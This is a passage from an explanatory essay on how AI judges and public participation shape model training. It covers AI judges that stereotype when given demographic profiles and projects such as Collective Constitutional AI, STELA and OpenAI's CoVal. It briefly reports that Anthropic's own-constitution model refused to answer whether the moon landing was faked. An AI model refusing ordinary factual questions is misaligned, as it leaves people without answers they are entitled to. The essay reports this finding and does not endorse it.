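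*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on 43,402 human ratings of how intimate, offensive or polite texts were. The ratings came from the collection Orlikowski and colleagues had used to test demographic predictions. For each text, the researchers compared the spread of a group's ratings with the probabilities the model gave to the five possible ratings. The match score is 1 when the two are identical and 0 when they sit at opposite ends of the scale.

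Without a profile, the models best matched White and college-educated people. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step on the five-point scale.

Adding a profile had almost no effect on these models on average, because it improved the match for some groups, including White people and men, and worsened it for others. The match worsened most on offensiveness. Ratings in the table run from 0 to 1, so one step on the scale is 0.25.

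| Profile | Group's actual difference from the average rating | How far the profile moved the judges' ratings | Change in match with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |

Women and other raters found the comments about equally offensive, but telling an AI judge to answer as a woman made it rate them as more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile triggers a stereotype. Models without instruction training improved for every group when given a profile, so instruction training may cause the stereotyping. Larger models matched people better overall but didn't respond to profiles any more accurately.

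More detailed profiles don't solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested five open models with every combination of the demographic details recorded in five datasets. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On toxicity, telling the Mistral model a rater's LGBTQ status and politics raised kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. But on politeness, adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

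Agreement usually peaked with one to three details and fell when the prompt included all eight, though some models did best with none. Luck may exaggerate the advantage of using one to three details. Eight details form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so the smaller sets had more chances to produce a high score. But if luck were the whole explanation, sets of four would have done best, because there are 70 of them.

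In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) asked whose judgements models resemble by default. They ran four small models on four datasets about harmful content and looked at cases where a model chose a rating that no human had chosen. They summarised each model's behaviour in those cases and compared it with that of individual raters in the one dataset with balanced demographic information.

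When the summaries came from the other three datasets, the models least resembled men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most resembled women aged 30–50 from Oceania. About 22% of the men were among the quarter of raters closest to the models, compared with about 29% of the women. The men were also the largest group in the dataset, so a shortage of raters doesn't explain the gap. But this is weak evidence about the models now used as judges. The pattern shifted when the summaries came from the same dataset as the raters. The results were otherwise nearly identical for all four models. Lai and colleagues attribute this to shared training text, but the method may also be too coarse to tell models apart, because it reduces each model or rater to three numbers.

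Kempermann and colleagues' judge had an easier task, because its profiles contained facts that affect whether advice is safe. A judge given a demographic label has to guess how a person feels. AI judges may therefore reduce the gap in knowledge between rater and user, but developers who want to know what Black women find offensive should still ask them.

### Consistency and its price

AI judges avoid some of the problems caused by paid raters' working conditions, since they don't get tired and have no reason to rush to earn more. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 criteria, too many to feasibly grade by hand. Different judges using the same marking guide can also give very consistent scores. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical consultations, three AI judges from different companies gave average scores within 3% of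 one another.

However, consistent judging is only as useful as its criteria. If a hundred hurried raters check a hundred answers that give a wrong dose, some will probably notice the error. A judge whose guide doesn't mention the dose may miss it every time, in which case training won't penalize the mistake. Using three judges wouldn't help much if they all had the same guide.

Publishing the criteria offers the best chance of repairing such mistakes. Hisada and colleagues could correct HealthBench for Japan because OpenAI had published it, and they released their own revisions with the physicians' reasons. Patients could likewise correct a marking guide for questions like the daughter's, but only if the developer published the guide and used their corrections to change the reward.

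## Can the people affected help decide what the model is taught?

People affected by a model can rate its answers, help write the rules that other raters follow, or have power over whether the developer uses those rules. If the daughter only rates answers about her father's tablets, she can't ask for anything the answers leave out. If she helps write the rules, she can ask that the chatbot always find out which tablet somebody takes. Her father can do the same, even if he has never used a chatbot. But unless they also have some power over the outcome, the developer can consult them both without changing anything.

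Collecting ratings from a wider public, as Community Alignment did in five countries, is the most limited form of participation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each run projects in which people also helped shape rules.

### A constitution written by vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, asked members of the American public in 2023 how a chatbot should behave. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools couldn't match them on race. The team excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

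Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything it considered irrelevant, 275 remained.

Software then grouped participants by how similarly they had voted. It found two groups, one with about 65% of the people and the other with about 35%. The team scored each statement by

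group-aware consensus = (share of one group that agrees) × (share of the other that agrees)

Suppose 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 72% of all participants support it, so it would win an ordinary vote, but its score is only 0.36. The team kept statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. The researchers chose this cutoff so that the public constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

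Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for an AI judge. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Its rules mostly described what the model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what it should avoid.

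### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which drew on public input. The models did about equally well on general knowledge and school mathematics. In a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous, the model with the public constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

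The public model also reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the company's model did, by two to three points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. This is surprising because the public model's rules came from a representative sample. Huang and colleagues think it scored lower because it declined to give opinions more often, which rules about impartiality would encourage. People may not want a chatbot to share their opinions, even if they would enjoy hearing it agree with them. This is a reason to ask people about rules as well as answers, since they can decide how they want to be treated before flattery influences their choice.

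The public model gave more information on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Paid raters then compared the models. They found no clear difference in helpfulness and slightly preferred the company's version on harmlessness. The harmlessness gap was 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, and was only just statistically significant. The raters came from Surge, so the 1,002 people who had written the rules didn't judge whether the model followed them.

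Nobody measured that directly, either. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The experiment is good evidence that changing the constitution changes the model, but weaker evidence that the model behaves as the public asked.

Anthropic kept the power to decide how to use the result. It later added one principle from this research, on disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

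### Small groups with time to talk

A national sample contains few people from any one minority, and voting on a website gives them little chance to explain their views. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) tried a slower method at Google DeepMind. They held two online discussions with each of four groups in the US (women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants), with 44 people in total.

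Experts on abuse aimed at each group suggested themes, a language model generated conversations from those themes, and the researchers picked ambiguous examples. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, then rated them again. They received $150 for about two hours. A group had roughly 10 to 15 minutes per conversation, while some of the data workers in the union's survey had five minutes to read and grade an essay-length text alone.

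In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about scholarships for a doctorate. The chatbot replied that after five years in industry the user was "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant said it should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred the user to somebody who could. That response would have been much like the careful answer about the tablets. Anthropic's workers in 2022 had tended to give lower ratings to answers that expressed uncertainty, but people with time to discuss an answer wanted more uncertainty expressed. The tasks were too different to show that discussion was the reason.

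Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the wording was faithful to what people had said. Bergman and colleagues then compared these rules with the ones developers had written for Claude, Llama 2 and Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot.

| Share of rules about | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
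| Impartiality | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| Helpfulness | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| Humility, such as not making assumptions about the user | 5% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Human rights | 11% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

The table doesn't show that these communities care less about harm or human rights. The conversations mostly concerned prejudice, so participants had little reason to bring up weapons or privacy. Differences between the four communities are even less reliable, because each community produced only 21 to 30 rules and the differences often amounted to one or two rules.

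STELA falls between rating and rule-writing because participants judged answers and gave reasons, while the researchers wrote the rules. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in Samiksha, a project for testing health chatbots. Community members work with subject experts to create the categories for judging answers, a role that patients didn't have in HealthBench.

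### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. Participants had to be able to read English, but could explain their choices in their own language.

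Participants ranked answers but didn't review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the document, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is only a rough measure of support for the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had previously learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

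OpenAI drafted changes in two ways. A model looked for patterns in the disagreements and tested new wording, while a researcher read people's responses and proposed changes. The researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, lists some of the results.

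| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, if it isn't manipulative | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for more research and safeguards |

The adopted change clarified a rule that already allowed general political persuasion, whereas the other two would have loosened restrictions. Less than two months later, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI had already intended to move in that direction, so the announcement doesn't show that the survey changed the company's mind.

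### Developments in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI released the criteria that participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, each rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn him about the law and challenge the stereotype. These criteria protect the women who might apply, who are affected but aren't in the conversation.

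The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict one another. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and an answer's score depends on the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion that 16 people rate at 10 has a weight of 20, and one that a single person writes and rates at 10 has a weight of 10, so an unusual concern keeps some influence. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the dominant views.

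When 982 people ranked new answers, they preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The criteria therefore reflect some of what people want but don't predict individual choices very well. Hitzig and colleagues also stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, so releasing them didn't commit the company to anything.

The companies still make the final decisions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes and a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final version, with public input as one source of feedback. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and other contributors, and thanks external reviewers.

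People outside the AI companies have proposed stronger forms of participation. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. Both proposals concern much broader questions than how to rate an answer.

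| Project | What participants did | Who decided whether to use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Wrote rules and voted on them | Anthropic |
| STELA | Rated and discussed answers, from which researchers wrote rules | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI's survey and CoVal | Ranked answers and wrote criteria | OpenAI |

None of these projects gave participants binding power.

### Is this just another group of paid raters?

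All three companies paid for or recruited a sample, and each sample left people out. People who had never heard of generative AI couldn't help write Anthropic's public constitution, although a chatbot might still affect them, as it affects the dizzy father.

But how the organisers choose people and what they ask them to do matter more than whether people are paid. Without payment, only people with spare time could take part, and paying jurors doesn't make their verdicts worthless. STELA's participants spoke about their own experience and had time to change their minds, which is very different from guessing what a stranger wanted from one line of text.

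Participants also judge hypothetical cases. OpenAI's participants ranked answers to invented prompts one at a time, and the company notes that they could support erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. But some distance from a real case can help people write rules. A landlord who wants his tenant out this month would probably judge a threatening letter more leniently than if he were deciding what chatbots should write for landlords in general. Developers could use both rules and concrete cases by having participants write rules, showing them what the trained model does, and letting them revise the rules. OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with participants, so it couldn't be sure it had understood their views.

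### Who chooses the questions?

A company can also steer the result by deciding what to ask. In the Anthropic project, the team excluded a suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, because the model couldn't do so. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an agent that can send emails could report a crime. The suggestion would now raise a serious question that the public might want to discuss.

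The organisers let participants add their own ideas. Participants on Polis wrote far more statements than the researchers had supplied, and STELA's first session with each community included a question about what the examples had missed. But the agenda was limited to how a chatbot should talk, so participants couldn't decide whether a company should release it at all, or whether it should answer medical questions.

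Some of those decisions may not belong to companies. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, argues that whether AI should identify bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. But McMullan and Frazier (2026) point out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that US legislatures run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech if they make rules about what a model's constitution must contain. A company that voluntarily agreed to follow a citizens' decision would probably avoid that problem.

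### Approval without power

Consultation can make a company's decisions look more democratic than they are. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes public input as a "legitimacy mechanism" that presents a constitution as the judgement of the wider community rather than of a small engineering team. If the team can still reject any of that input, presenting the constitution this way is close to what Coyne calls misattribution. Bergman and colleagues warn that participation can also be extractive, meaning that communities give their time and experience to improve a product that mainly benefits its developer.

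Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, makes a related complaint about the industry's plans to regulate itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a safety standards body that they will fund themselves. They say they modelled it on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, but unlike that organisation, it has no government agency overseeing it.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the final decision inside the company. OpenAI's participants favoured more tailored political content, and each example may have looked harmless. Someone ranking four answers can't easily see what happens when a chatbot writes millions of political messages, each aimed at a particular reader. A binding vote could have forced OpenAI to allow such messages.

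However, that is partly an argument against asking people to judge isolated examples. A citizens' assembly could hear evidence about mass persuasion before it voted. A company could also give participants some power while keeping the ability to stop a dangerous rule. For example, it could promise in advance that if a rule wins a set level of support, it will either adopt it or publish its reasons for refusing within a month and let an independent panel decide whether they are good enough.

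Even non-binding consultation has some value when the company publishes the results, because outsiders can then compare what people asked for with what the company did. Anthropic and OpenAI both released participants' input.

### Should some people's votes count for more?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's process was still a kind of majority rule. The scoring offers some protection, since a statement needs support from both groups. But the software grouped people by their overall voting patterns, not by who might be harmed. Suppose a statement would harm 5% of each group, and those people all vote against it while everyone else agrees. It would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily enter the constitution.

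An alternative is to give more weight to people with more at stake. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey defended this idea for democratic decisions in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). Suppose 100 people vote on whether a chatbot must ask which medicine someone takes before discussing a missed dose. Ten of them take tablets that are dangerous to stop suddenly, and the other 90 would mostly find the question a nuisance.

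| | For the rule | Against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people with little at stake | 30 | 60 |
| 10 people who take the dangerous tablets | 9 | 1 |
| Total, counting everyone equally | 39 | 61 |
| Total, counting the ten people's votes five times | 75 | 65 |

The rule loses an ordinary vote but wins the weighted one, as it would with any weight above 3.75. It would have failed under group-aware consensus, which lets a minority block a rule that would hurt it but not pass a rule it needs. Even if the software had separated these two groups perfectly, the rule's score would have been 0.33 × 0.9, or 0.30.

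The hard part is deciding who has more at stake. If the developer doesn't check people's claims, three of the 60 opponents could falsely say they take the tablets, and the rule would lose by 77 to 75. Asking for medical records would prevent this but would seriously intrude on people's privacy. A pharmacy or a patients' charity could invite people instead, so the developer would never see the records, but this would miss anyone who gets the prescription next year.

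Stakes can also conflict. When people vote on a rule about letters to tenants, a tenant might risk losing a home, while a landlord might need the rent to pay the mortgage. Whoever decides how much each person's vote counts may decide the result. For some rules it might be simpler to consult the people most at risk separately, as STELA did, and require the company to respond publicly to their objections.

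### A say for raters

Huang and colleagues say participatory methods could give more influence to data labellers, users and communities harmed by biased models. InstructGPT's raters could already raise difficult cases in a shared chat room, but the researchers settled them. A stronger form of participation would let raters propose changes to the guidelines, vote on them and receive a written reply.

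Raters know better than anyone else which instructions in the guidelines contradict each other and which checks take longer than five minutes. When Google began encouraging raters to score the parts of specialised answers they understood, the raters could have proposed a separate mark for "I can't judge whether this is safe". Developers could also borrow from CoVal and let raters add a missing criterion whenever they compare two answers.

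But raters have their own interests. Those paid per task might vote for rules that are quicker to apply, though hourly pay would reduce this problem. Those who fear dismissal might not criticise the guidelines, and anonymous votes or elected representatives would help with that. Raters would still be voting as workers, so the developer would need to ask patients and carers separately whether a chatbot should discuss a missed dose before it knows which tablet was missed.
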